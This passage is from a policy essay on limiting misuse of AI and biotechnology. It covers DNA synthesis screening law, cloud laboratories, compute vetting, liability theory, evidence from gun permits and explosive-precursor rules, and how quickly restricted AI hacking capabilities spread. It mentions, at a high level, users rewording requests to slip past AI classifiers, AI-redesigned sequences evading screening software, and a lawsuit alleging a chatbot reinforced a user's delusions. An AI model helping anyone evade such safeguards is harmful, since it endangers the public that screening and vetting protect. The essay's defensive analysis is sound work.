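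Developers have since updated the software to catch more of these designs. In laboratory tests, a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way did not reliably keep working, so a sequence that gets past the software may be useless to an attacker. But Zakaria and colleagues cite later tests in which the updated programs still had difficulty detecting fragments of AI-redesigned sequences, though some did better than others.

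Software that predicts what a protein does, whatever its sequence looks like, might be a more lasting fix. Sentinel Bio funds a company working on this, but its staff don't consider disguised sequences the most urgent problem. Some suppliers don't screen orders at all, so an attacker doesn't need to disguise one.

### How many suppliers need to screen

IFP argues that screening is worthwhile even if an attacker needs only one careless supplier, because an attacker who doesn't know which suppliers screen takes a risk with every order. It compares screening with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police trace stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. The comparison probably makes screening look more effective than it is. Most car thieves steal repeatedly and have many chances to be caught, whereas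 someone planning a biological attack may need only one successful purchase.

Sentinel Bio's own model gives a less favorable result than the car example. Going from 10% to 20% of suppliers makes little difference, and the benefit grows quickly only after 50% to 60%. Sentinel Bio's target is 80%.

A simpler calculation shows how much an attacker's chance of success depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose suppliers that screen orders catch 90% of the dangerous ones, the attacker chooses suppliers at random, and one successful order is enough. After each refusal, the attacker either tries again or stops, because they are arrested or lose their nerve. The table gives the chance that the attacker eventually gets the DNA.

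| Share of suppliers that screen | No refusal stops the attacker | Half of refusals do | Nine in ten do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 90% | 84% |
| 50% | 100% | 71% | 58% |
| 80% | 100% | 44% | 30% |
| 100% | 100% | 18% | 11% |

If nobody follows up on refused orders, screening only delays a persistent attacker. Reporting these buyers to the police therefore matters as much as refusing their orders. The delay also depends on the attacker choosing suppliers at random. Someone who can identify a supplier that doesn't screen will succeed at the first attempt, even if 99% of the others do.

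For this reason, IFP warns against publishing lists of suppliers that screen. The US government is about to publish one. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the government's new policy provides for a public list of approved suppliers, which researchers need to know where they may buy. Suppliers that aren't on the list may still screen, but it will help an attacker narrow the search for one that doesn't.

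### The law in December 2026

The United States has required some buyers to use suppliers that screen, but has no general law requiring every supplier to screen. The White House science office (OSTP) issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in 2024, following President Biden's executive order on AI. The framework required recipients of federal money for life-science research to buy from suppliers that said they screened. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes a planned change that would have lowered the minimum length of the sequences suppliers had to check from 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, to 50 in October 2026.

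Before that happened, President Trump ordered the science office in May 2025 to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The White House issued the replacement 18 months later, on 5 November 2026, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The policy takes effect in phases and won't be fully in force until October 2027.

Approved suppliers will have to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that NIST, the US standards agency, has verified. They will also have to check who is buying, report flagged orders to federal authorities, and keep the records for at least eight years. NIST will test the software and the suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them, which should give better evidence than a supplier's own assurance. Approved benchtop machines must not run any job that verified software hasn't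 authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, even if only one researcher was responsible.

However, all of this applies only to people and organisations that take federal research money. An estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens has no such funding, and a private buyer planning an attack has no reason to apply for a grant. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science*'s reporting, says Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes the policy will lead suppliers to screen everyone. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that it doesn't require changes to benchtop machines already in laboratories. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines or offer trade-ins, but doesn't require it. NIST may also lack the money to do its part on time.

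Two bills in Congress would extend the duty to private customers' orders. Senators Cotton and Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. H.R. 10197 was introduced in the House on 31 August and referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants the sponsors to combine the bills and get the combined bill enacted early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

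The European Union's proposed Biotech Act, from December 2025, would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) put the maximum penalty at 5% of a company's annual global revenue and expect adoption in 2027. Britain has had voluntary guidance since October 2024 and has named mandatory screening a priority. IFP cites an estimate that a British mandate would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, mostly by preventing pandemics. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on how many pandemics screening would prevent. A New Zealand bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

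China has about a third of the companies that make gene-length DNA and no national screening requirement. Foreign customers can still influence suppliers there and elsewhere. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, so a rule for the whole US market would affect many foreign companies. Even the 2024 framework led at least one German supplier to adopt better screening software, because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

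### Cloud laboratories and contract research firms

Someone who can't do an experiment may be able to pay to have it done. Contract research firms run experiments for clients, and cloud laboratories let customers direct automated equipment over the internet. Both could help beginners get past the practical difficulties that stopped most participants in the Active Site trial. An AI model might write the instructions for a robot or an experienced technician to carry out.

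The same dependence on outside help gives laboratories a chance to stop dangerous work. Unlike a DNA supplier, which sees one order, a laboratory may see the protocol, samples and results, and can stop halfway through. It could ask for a client's biosafety approval before handling a dangerous organism, much as a penetration-testing firm should ask for the network owner's permission. IFP expects controls at such laboratories to become more important as they offer more microbiology.

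Governments have given contract laboratories much less attention than DNA suppliers. The November policy concerns purchases of DNA and synthesis machines, so it doesn't cover which experiments a contract laboratory should refuse. The laboratories also face a version of the split-order problem, because a client can give each firm one harmless-looking step. Many honest clients split their work this way to protect trade secrets.

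IFP suggests a shared credential that a biologist could obtain once and use with both DNA suppliers and AI companies. Contract laboratories could accept it too. This would spare legitimate researchers repeated checks and might reveal suspicious activity spread across several companies. However, a person who obtained the credential dishonestly would gain access to both the AI advice and the materials.

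### Computing power

Computing power is an input to AI itself. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and few companies can provide them. In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed a know-your-customer scheme under which cloud companies would check customers who rent more than a set amount of computing power, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. A cloud company can cut off a customer in the middle of a training run, whereas a company that sells chips has little control over them after delivery.

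In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could assist malicious cyber activity. The rule's legal basis was a 2021 executive order on foreign cyberattacks, which supported the identity checks, and Biden's AI order. The department had not completed the rule when Trump withdrew the AI order in January 2025.

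Congress has concentrated on a related gap in American export controls, which can stop a company from shipping advanced chips to China but may not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in a data centre abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let the Department of Commerce control this remote access too.

Checks on large customers are suited to catching large training runs, which are expensive and hard to hide from the company that owns the chips. They are much less likely to catch someone who modifies an existing model. The retraining run by O'Brien and colleagues, for example, needed only two chips for about 17 hours, which is an ordinary rental for a student or a small business. Biological design tools can also be dangerous with far less computing power than a leading chatbot needs. Biden's order therefore set its reporting threshold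 a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Cloud companies' checks on customers who rent computing power above a threshold would miss nearly all ordinary use of a finished model. When a person asks a chatbot for help, the cloud company's customer is the developer that runs the chatbot. Someone who runs a downloaded model may need only one rented machine, or none. To catch those who do rent one, a cloud company would have to lower the threshold until it covered millions of ordinary customers, and then inspect what they were doing on their machines.

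## Vetting beforehand and accountability afterwards

A cloud company could record who rented each machine and give the record to the police after a crime, without inspecting what customers do on the machines. Its customers would then be accountable, though nobody had vetted them. People often confuse vetting with accountability because one identity check can serve both. But vetting depends on a prediction that a person won't do harm. Accountability can work without that prediction because it admits anyone who can be found and held responsible, and relies on the prospect of punishment to deter most of them from doing harm.

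Driving involves both vetting and accountability. A driving test vets the driver, and a number plate lets the police trace the car. Either can be missing while the other is in place, as when someone who passed the test removes the plates, or someone who never took it drives a registered car.

### Checked but unrecorded, recorded but unchecked

Suppose a vaccine laboratory passes every check and then uses an AI model under an agreement that the supplier stores none of its requests. Some organisations in Anthropic's cybersecurity programme may use models in a similar way for internal work. If one of the laboratory's 40 employees uses the model to plan an attack, investigators may never learn who it was, or even that a model was involved.

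Now suppose a student signs up with her own bank card. The supplier doesn't check her background, but it stores every request she makes and every action the model takes for her. If she uses the model to break into her university's server, investigators can reconstruct each step of the attack from these records, but only after the model has helped her carry it out.

Vetting misses dangerous people who have clean records, while accountability doesn't deter those who don't mind being caught or are confident that they won't be. Accountability does make access much easier for people without formal credentials. A self-taught penetration tester with no certificates and no employer can't pass a credential check, but she can give her name and accept the consequences of what she does.

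### When the threat of paying works

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1983; published in a law journal in 1984), compares liability, which makes people pay for harm afterwards, with rules that constrain them beforehand, to show when liability is enough. Liability works poorly if the person responsible can't pay for all the harm, may never face a lawsuit, or knows less about the risk than the authorities do. The choice also depends on how much each system costs to run.

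The threat of a lawsuit deters someone only as much as they expect to pay. If a fraud costs its victim $20,000 and half of all fraudsters escape, a fraudster who must repay only what he took expects to pay $10,000. A court can raise that to the full $20,000 by doubling the damages to $40,000. In general, damages have to equal the harm divided by the chance of having to pay, and this works only if the wrongdoer has that much money.

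A fraudster who uses AI to write fake invoices might be able to pay a penalty large enough to deter the fraud. If a ransomware gang does $5 million of damage and has a 2% chance of ever facing a court, the penalty would have to be $250 million for the average penalty per attack to equal the damage, and few gangs could pay that. No penalty would be large enough for someone who kills thousands of people.

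| Condition | Fraudster | Ransomware gang | Would-be mass killer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can they pay for the harm? | Often, if the sums are small | Rarely | No |
| Might they escape a lawsuit? | Sometimes | Usually, if they work from a country that won't hand them over | Yes, by hiding or by dying in the attack |
| Do the authorities know the risk better? | No, a fake invoice does what the fraudster expects | Often, since the gang may not know that a server supports a hospital | Yes, about how far a pathogen would spread |

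Shavell was writing about accidents, in which people weigh the cost of taking care. The people in the table intend harm, so telling a killer more about a pathogen would only make the killer more dangerous. They can also face prison, which deters even people who have no money. But the police have to catch them first, and prison doesn't deter someone who plans to die.

When serious harm is rare, holding people accountable afterwards costs less than vetting everyone beforehand. Shavell's *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage Of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* attributes the saving to examining people's conduct only after harm has occurred. If vetting a customer costs $10, vetting a million of them costs $10 million. If ten of them go on to cause harm and each investigation costs $100,000, investigating costs $1 million. A court can also examine ten cases in much more detail than a supplier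 could examine a million applications. The saving is a good reason to rely on accountability for small frauds, but not for harm as severe as a pandemic.

The two methods can also make up for each other's weaknesses. Regulators often don't know enough to set the right rules, and wrongdoers often escape or can't pay. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both is generally better than relying on one. For AI, this suggests that records alone are adequate for capabilities useful mainly in petty fraud. Hacking tools that could shut down a hospital need vetting as well as records, and help with pathogens has to be controlled mainly through vetting.

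### Whether the user's choice clears the supplier

Shavell's conditions look more favorable to liability when applied to the company that supplied the AI. A leading developer has money and a known address, and it knows its model better than any regulator does. Suing it would avoid most of the problems with suing a ransomware gang, but that doesn't settle whether it deserves to pay for what the gang did.

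The case for clearing the supplier starts from the premise that a user who freely and knowingly causes harm is responsible for it. Common-law courts have long treated another person's deliberate, informed act as breaking the chain of causation, which is why a shop that sells a burglar his crowbar doesn't have to pay for the jewellery he steals. The rule also has a moral purpose, because suppliers who had to answer for whatever their customers chose to do would have to treat every customer as a suspect.

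One reply is that the supplier could foresee the misuse. Foreseeability supports a duty to take reasonable precautions, but it supports responsibility for a particular crime only if the supplier ignored warning signs. Someone who lends a car to a drunk friend can't excuse the loan by saying that the friend chose to drive, because the risk of drunk driving is what made the loan careless. AI developers can't easily claim surprise at misuse either, since they test their models for it and publish the results. But foreseeing that some customer will do harm is different from foreseeing that a particular customer will. Every large seller of kitchen knives can expect one of its knives to be used in a stabbing, and few people think it should stop selling them.

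Complicity is a more serious charge. A supplier that knows what a customer intends and helps anyway shares in the wrong. American courts have made complicity hard to establish. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by letting Islamic State use their services as anyone else could. In 2025 it rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales to traffickers.

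These precedents don't fit AI agents well. A social media company mostly passes on what its users post, whereas an agent may find the weak server, write the attack code and run it. That is closer to taking part in the crime than to supplying a tool for it. But it is unclear whether a company knows about a criminal's plans when its model has processed them and no employee has seen them. If courts say that a company knows only what its employees have seen, companies will have a reason not to look. If it is instead presumed to know everything in its logs, a company with a billion stored conversations would know about thousands of crimes that it had no practical way to notice.

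The remaining reply, which doesn't depend on blame, is that sometimes only the supplier can prevent the harm. The police can't see a request to a model, and the victim doesn't know that an attack is coming, but the supplier can refuse the request or close the account. This is a strong reason to give suppliers a legal duty, but it weakens if the user could have got the same help elsewhere. A developer can prevent an attack if its model is the only one able to write the exploit, but if ten competitors have equally capable models, refusing will mostly send the attacker to one of them.

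### Gun dealers, pharmacists and bartenders

American law already holds some sellers responsible for what their customers do, but to very different degrees.

Gun dealers have the most protection. They must run a background check and keep a record of the sale, but a 2005 federal law shields them and gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes customers commit with their products. A dealer can lose that protection, for example by knowingly breaking a law on gun sales or by supplying someone obviously likely to misuse the weapon.

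Pharmacists have to exercise more judgement. The doctor who prescribes a controlled drug is mainly responsible for the prescription, but federal rules give the pharmacist a "corresponding responsibility" not to fill one that has no legitimate medical purpose. Pharmacy chains accused of ignoring warning signs about opioid prescriptions have agreed to pay billions of dollars in settlements.

A bartender has no credential to rely on and judges the customer's condition directly. In most US states, someone hurt by a drunk driver can sue the bar if it served a visibly drunk customer or a minor. The bar is liable only for crashes caused by customers it should have refused to serve.

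An AI supplier resembles all three. It can rely on an outside check, like a dealer, or on a professional's credentials, like a pharmacist. It also sees the customer's behaviour as it happens, like a bartender, and its responsibility is clearest in that role. The equivalent of visible drunkenness might be a user who states a malicious purpose, or an account approved for testing hospital networks that starts attacking a bank. Under a rule of this kind, a supplier would be liable for ignoring such signs but not for being fooled by a good liar. The comparison is imperfect because a bartender watches a few dozen people, while an AI company has to rely on software to watch millions. Users can also hide the signs more easily than a drunk customer can, by rewording a request until the classifier lets it through.

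### Making developers pay

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants to go further than the bartender's rule. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing frontier AI with blasting or keeping a pet tiger. The law treats blasting and keeping a tiger as abnormally dangerous and applies *strict liability*, under which whoever does them pays for the harm even if they were careful. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his main law review article, identifies the need to prove negligence as one of two main shortcomings of current US law. Negligence is hard to prove when only the developer understands what precautions were possible.

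Strict liability doesn't solve the problem of harm too large to pay for. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI would come from catastrophes after which compensation wouldn't be feasible. He therefore proposes punitive damages that make developers pay for those risks in advance, when they are sued over a smaller accident.

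Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing a model carries a 1 in 100 chance of a $10 million incident and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The catastrophe adds $1 million of expected harm, but no company could pay $1 trillion in damages afterwards. If a court adds $100 million in punitive damages whenever the smaller incident happens, the developer has a 1 in 100 chance of paying them, which brings that $1 million into its expected costs.

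The scheme requires someone to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and if estimates differ a thousandfold, so do the damages. It also requires a smaller incident before the large one. Computer attacks come in all sizes, so a court would have plenty of chances to award damages before a catastrophe, but a large biological attack might happen without a smaller one first.

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). An insurer that might have to pay for misuse by a developer's customers would have a financial reason to check how the developer vets them, and could charge more if the vetting is careless.

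Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see a smaller role for lawsuits, mostly filling gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, because he thinks liability deals directly with the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. For deliberate misuse, though, strict liability has a drawback that the tiger comparison obscures. A developer would pay for the harm that criminals do with its model but collect only part of the benefit that hospitals and small firms get from it, so it might refuse anyone who looked slightly risky, as banks do when they drop poor customers. A duty of reasonable care gives developers less reason to refuse those customers and seems the better rule for most cybersecurity help. The case for strict liability is stronger where few people have a legitimate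 use and the harm could be enormous.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care against the risk of critical harms that a model caused or "materially enabled". The state's attorney general could have sued developers that didn't. The bill sensibly excluded harm based on information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

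Courts have also begun to hear claims against AI companies over harm caused by their users. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her son's delusions before he killed her. The claim concerns a chatbot's influence on a user's intentions, so it leaves open who is liable when a model gives someone who already intends harm the skill to cause it.

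### What logs are for

A court in such a case would need a log to decide how much the model contributed. A useful log records the requests, the answers and any actions an agent took. It can show whether the model supplied the step the attacker was missing or only repeated textbook material. It can also clear an innocent user, or a supplier whose model refused.

When someone has stolen access, logs are more reliable than account names for identifying them. The man who breached 14 companies, for example, used stolen access but identified himself in his sessions.

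How long a log remains useful depends on the delay between the AI's help and the harm. A hacker may attack within hours of asking for advice, so keeping records for a month would often be enough. Someone planning a biological attack may need a year or more to prepare, and the investigation can take years more, as the seven-year anthrax investigation did. A supplier that deleted its biology records after 30 days would have little to offer investigators. But keeping them for a decade would expose honest scientists' unpublished ideas to theft for that whole time. A supplier could reduce that exposure by keeping only the requests its classifiers flagged, but it would then lose the harmless-looking requests from a dangerous project that someone had split up.

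Logs deter people only if they believe someone will read them. Suppliers, however, have a reason not to look for or record warning signs, since a victim's lawyer could use those records as evidence. American banks have legal protection when they report suspicious customers. AI companies would have more reason to check their logs if they had similar protection for reporting and faced a penalty for failing to keep records.

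### Handgun permits in Connecticut and Missouri

No one has yet measured whether vetting reduces the misuse of AI. Guns provide the best data on vetting for a dangerous product that many people own lawfully. Some US states have *permit-to-purchase* laws, which require a buyer to apply first to a public authority, often the police. The authority vets the application and starts a background check. Other states require a check only at the point of sale.

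Connecticut introduced a gun permit law in 1995, and Missouri repealed its own in 2007 after 86 years. Several research teams have studied these changes using *synthetic control*, which combines other states into an artificial comparison state with similar trends before the law changed. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a review of these studies, reports that Connecticut's law was associated with a 28% to 40% fall in gun homicides, and Missouri's repeal with a 47% rise in homicides. Connecticut's law was also associated with fewer gun suicides, and Missouri's repeal with more.

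Finding consistent results when one law was passed and another was repealed is more convincing than either result alone. But the results come from only two states, and something else could have changed in each. A more cautious estimate for Missouri that allows for this puts the increase at 0.9 to 1.3 gun homicides per 100,000 people, or roughly 54 to 78 deaths a year in a state of six million. After the repeal, a larger share of the guns that police recovered had come from sales within Missouri, which also fits the explanation that dangerous people found guns easier to get.

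Some killers probably just switched weapons. In St. Louis and Kansas City, gun homicides of Black residents rose by an estimated 19% after the repeal, while non-gun homicides of Black residents fell by 22%, so the total rose by less than gun homicides did.

*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* covers the whole country from 1976 to 2022. States that required a permit from every buyer had 18.3% fewer gun homicides than would otherwise be expected, and 15.4% fewer homicides of all kinds. Laws that required only a point-of-sale check were not associated with any reduction. RAND (2026) reviewed 207 studies of gun policy and is more guarded, though it has become more confident that permit laws "may reduce" homicides.

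If both kinds of law check a buyer's background, something else about the permit must explain the difference. Having to apply to the police may put off people who would lie to a shop assistant, or who plan to buy a gun for someone else. County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws* links permits that require fingerprints or an in-person application to fewer fatal mass shootings, and licensing in general to less gun trafficking. It also describes a Massachusetts study in which adding grounds for disqualification to an existing licence had no short-term effect on violence. The way people apply may therefore matter more than the number of grounds for disqualification.

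### Chemicals for homemade bombs

The European Union has tried to keep the ingredients of homemade explosives from the public while leaving them available to professionals. These chemicals are a closer analogy to AI than guns are, because they are dual-use. Shampoo, disinfectant and nail polish remover contain them in low concentrations, and industry uses stronger versions to treat metal and make medicines.

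Under a regulation that applied from September 2014, each country could ban public access to the listed substances, license buyers or register sales. Licensing vets buyers before a sale, while registration allows accountability afterwards by recording who bought what. Sellers also had to report suspicious transactions, including those involving a second list of chemicals that anyone could still buy.

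The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) concluded that the restrictions had not stopped people from getting the chemicals and misusing them. Attackers used homemade explosives in Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016, and deaths from terrorist bombings rose sharply in those two years. Many sellers didn't know the rules well enough. Differences between national systems also left security gaps, because a buyer who faced a ban in one country could look for looser rules in a neighbouring one.

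This record is discouraging, but it doesn't show that the rules were useless. Bombings had started rising after 2012, before the rules applied, and nobody knows how many people tried to buy the chemicals and gave up. The Commission also withheld details of incidents to avoid exposing weaknesses, so outsiders can't easily check its judgement.

The EU responded by replacing the earlier rules with a tighter system under *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019). Of the 28 countries listed in the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025), 17 ban public access and eight license at least some substances. Only Slovakia's entry still mentions registration. The Commission was still evaluating the new regulation in November 2025, so there is no measure yet of whether bans work better.

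### What carries over to software

The gun studies support the idea that a check can reduce ordinary violence even though it doesn't stop everyone. An 18% reduction in homicides saves many lives, but the same reduction would do little against catastrophic attacks, because it would leave between six and seven of the eight capable attackers in the earlier illustration. The evidence from guns is therefore more relevant to hacking for money, which many people attempt, than to biological weapons.

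Permits also worked where a public authority issued them, whereas AI companies run most of their own checks. Verifying a customer during sign-up is more like a point-of-sale check, which had no measurable effect on gun homicides. The resemblance may be superficial, since Anthropic asks penetration-testing firms for far more than a shop's background check requires. But it is a reason to test whether a step such as a live interview deters more attackers than another uploaded document.

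Sellers of guns and chemicals can't watch what happens to their products after the sale, but an AI supplier can observe how a customer uses its model and cut off access the same day. Accountability can therefore prevent further crimes as well as punish past ones. The supplier loses this control when the customer has a copy of the model.

Local restrictions are easier to evade for software than for physical goods. Missouri residents had to travel or find a trafficker to avoid their state's law, and European chemical buyers had to cross a border. An AI user refused by one supplier can apply to another within minutes, without having to travel.

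Researchers could compare AI companies' access programmes, much as they compared states, if the companies published how often they had closed vetted accounts for misuse. OpenAI opens its most permissive cybersecurity tier to individuals and Anthropic doesn't, so researchers could use their figures to see whether individuals abuse their access more than companies do. They would have to allow for attackers choosing where to apply, and for suppliers finding more misuse when they look harder for it.

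## How long a restricted capability stays restricted

Cutting off a dangerous customer achieves little if the customer can get the same help elsewhere. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model that can build complete cyberattacks by itself. Less than five months later, by the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that can also do this. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes the limited release of Mythos Preview as a head start for defenders and states that comparable models "have now arrived".

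### How a capability spreads

The simplest way for a restricted capability to spread is for a rival to develop it too. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking skill it had recorded, from both Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic restricted access to its model, but this could not stop OpenAI from reaching a similar level that month.

A rival may not need a new large training run. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all of the model's gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the training that follows the main run. Z.ai found that the model's hacking ability grew faster than expected, and its scores on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled. Interconnects' newsletter article, also titled *GLM-5.3*, gives Z.ai's skill as the simplest explanation for such progress, since the company has worked on this line of models for longer than almost anyone else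 in the industry.

A developer can also make a restricted capability available to anyone by publishing the model's weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people used or changed the model after the release. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, keep requiring organisations to register for their most capable hacking models.

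In *distillation*, a company sends a large number of prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. According to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, the agencies also recognise distillation as a legitimate research technique, so the dispute is about taking the outputs without permission.

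The White House had made a similar accusation in April without naming companies, describing tens of thousands of proxy accounts that hid who was sending the queries. Particle News' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distillation to Copy US AI Models* reports that the Chinese Embassy called that accusation baseless.

It is hard to establish from outside how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who calls it "part of the reason" for their rapid progress. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, doubts that the abilities of distilled models will last as American companies get better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Restricting a model should slow distillation, because rivals need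 to see a model's answers to imitate them. But Z.ai released GLM-5.3 while only approved organisations could use the Mythos models, so GLM-5.3 probably gained much of its hacking skill in other ways, perhaps including distillation from weaker public models.

The agencies want American developers to share information about suspicious accounts, since a distillation campaign may use several suppliers. MeriTalk reports that they also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. That could make the copied data less useful, but customers suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it.

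Stealing the weights would be faster than distillation. The thief would have the finished model at once and could run it without the developer's classifiers. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Trade secrets can help a rival build a model sooner, but the rival still has to build it. The forum members who got into Mythos Preview in April used the model without permission, and the reports don't say that they copied it.

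Falling costs then bring the capability to people with less money. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared the cost of running pairs of models on hacking tasks that both could always solve. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. Stronger open models cost more to run. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, cost about $42 per successful attack on AISI's simulated networks.

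Models also get smaller for a given level of ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best AI within a year. If the same pattern holds for hacking, a model comparable to Mythos Preview could run on a home computer by spring 2027.

### The measured gap

Three organisations have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking: AISI, CAISI (the US government's AI testing centre) and the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's October figures come from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The newest result is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, from 8 December 2026.

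| Measurement | Open-weight model | Closed models with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on practice networks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best closed models at the time | 6 to 7 months |
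| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 to 5 months |

AISI measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It concluded in December that the more recent, shorter gap had broadly held. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest practice network. Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's strongest model.

These figures could be wrong in either direction. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. This should affect AISI's new practice networks less, because they aren't public benchmarks. But AISI thinks its July tests slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. Different tests also give different results for the same model. If Barry's 6 to 7 months are counted back from GLM-5.3's release,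 its closed equivalents date from January or February, before Mythos Preview, yet Anthropic's researchers treat GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview as comparable.

On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos "within 6 to 12 months", or between December 2026 and June 2027. Less than three months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3. That model came from only one company, so it doesn't refute the prediction by itself, but by December Moonshot had also matched Mythos 5, a somewhat stronger model than the one Anthropic had in mind. The prediction now looks too slow. Anyone planning to restrict hacking abilities should probably expect the restriction to last about five months after the model appears, or less if someone steals the weights.

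### What a head start is worth

The argument for a temporary restriction is that defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything like it. Firefox is the most encouraging example. Its developer, Mozilla, used an early version of Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities, and fixed them in a single release, according to its post *The zero-days are numbered*. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in all in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 over the previous 14 months.

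Most software has no such team behind it. An example with invented figures shows why the repair rate matters. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in the software that attackers would target, and attackers get a similar model five months later. The harm depends on how many flaws attackers can use and for how long, so we can count one "flaw-month" for each month that each flaw is usable.

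With *S* flaws, *r* repairs a month and a lead of *L* months, *S* − *rL* flaws remain when the attackers catch up. If repairs continue at the same rate, the total exposure after that is

*(S − rL)² ÷ 2r*.

Without a head start, it is *S² ÷ 2r*.

| Repairs a month | Flaws left after five months | Flaw-months without a head start | Flaw-months with one | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 2,500 | 0 | 100% |
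| 100 | 500 | 5,000 | 1,250 | 75% |
| 20 | 900 | 25,000 | 20,250 | 19% |

A five-month lead is long enough for the fastest team to finish patching, but it does little for the slowest. If new code adds 20 serious flaws a month, the slowest team makes no progress, and even a lead of several years wouldn't help. By November, the open-source projects had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them through Glasswing, so they look more like the slowest team than the fastest.

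A repair also protects nobody until users install it. If installation takes two months, a team that repairs 100 flaws a month will have protected users from only 300 flaws by the time attackers catch up. The other 200 repairs, not yet installed, may help attackers, who can study a published fix to find the flaw.

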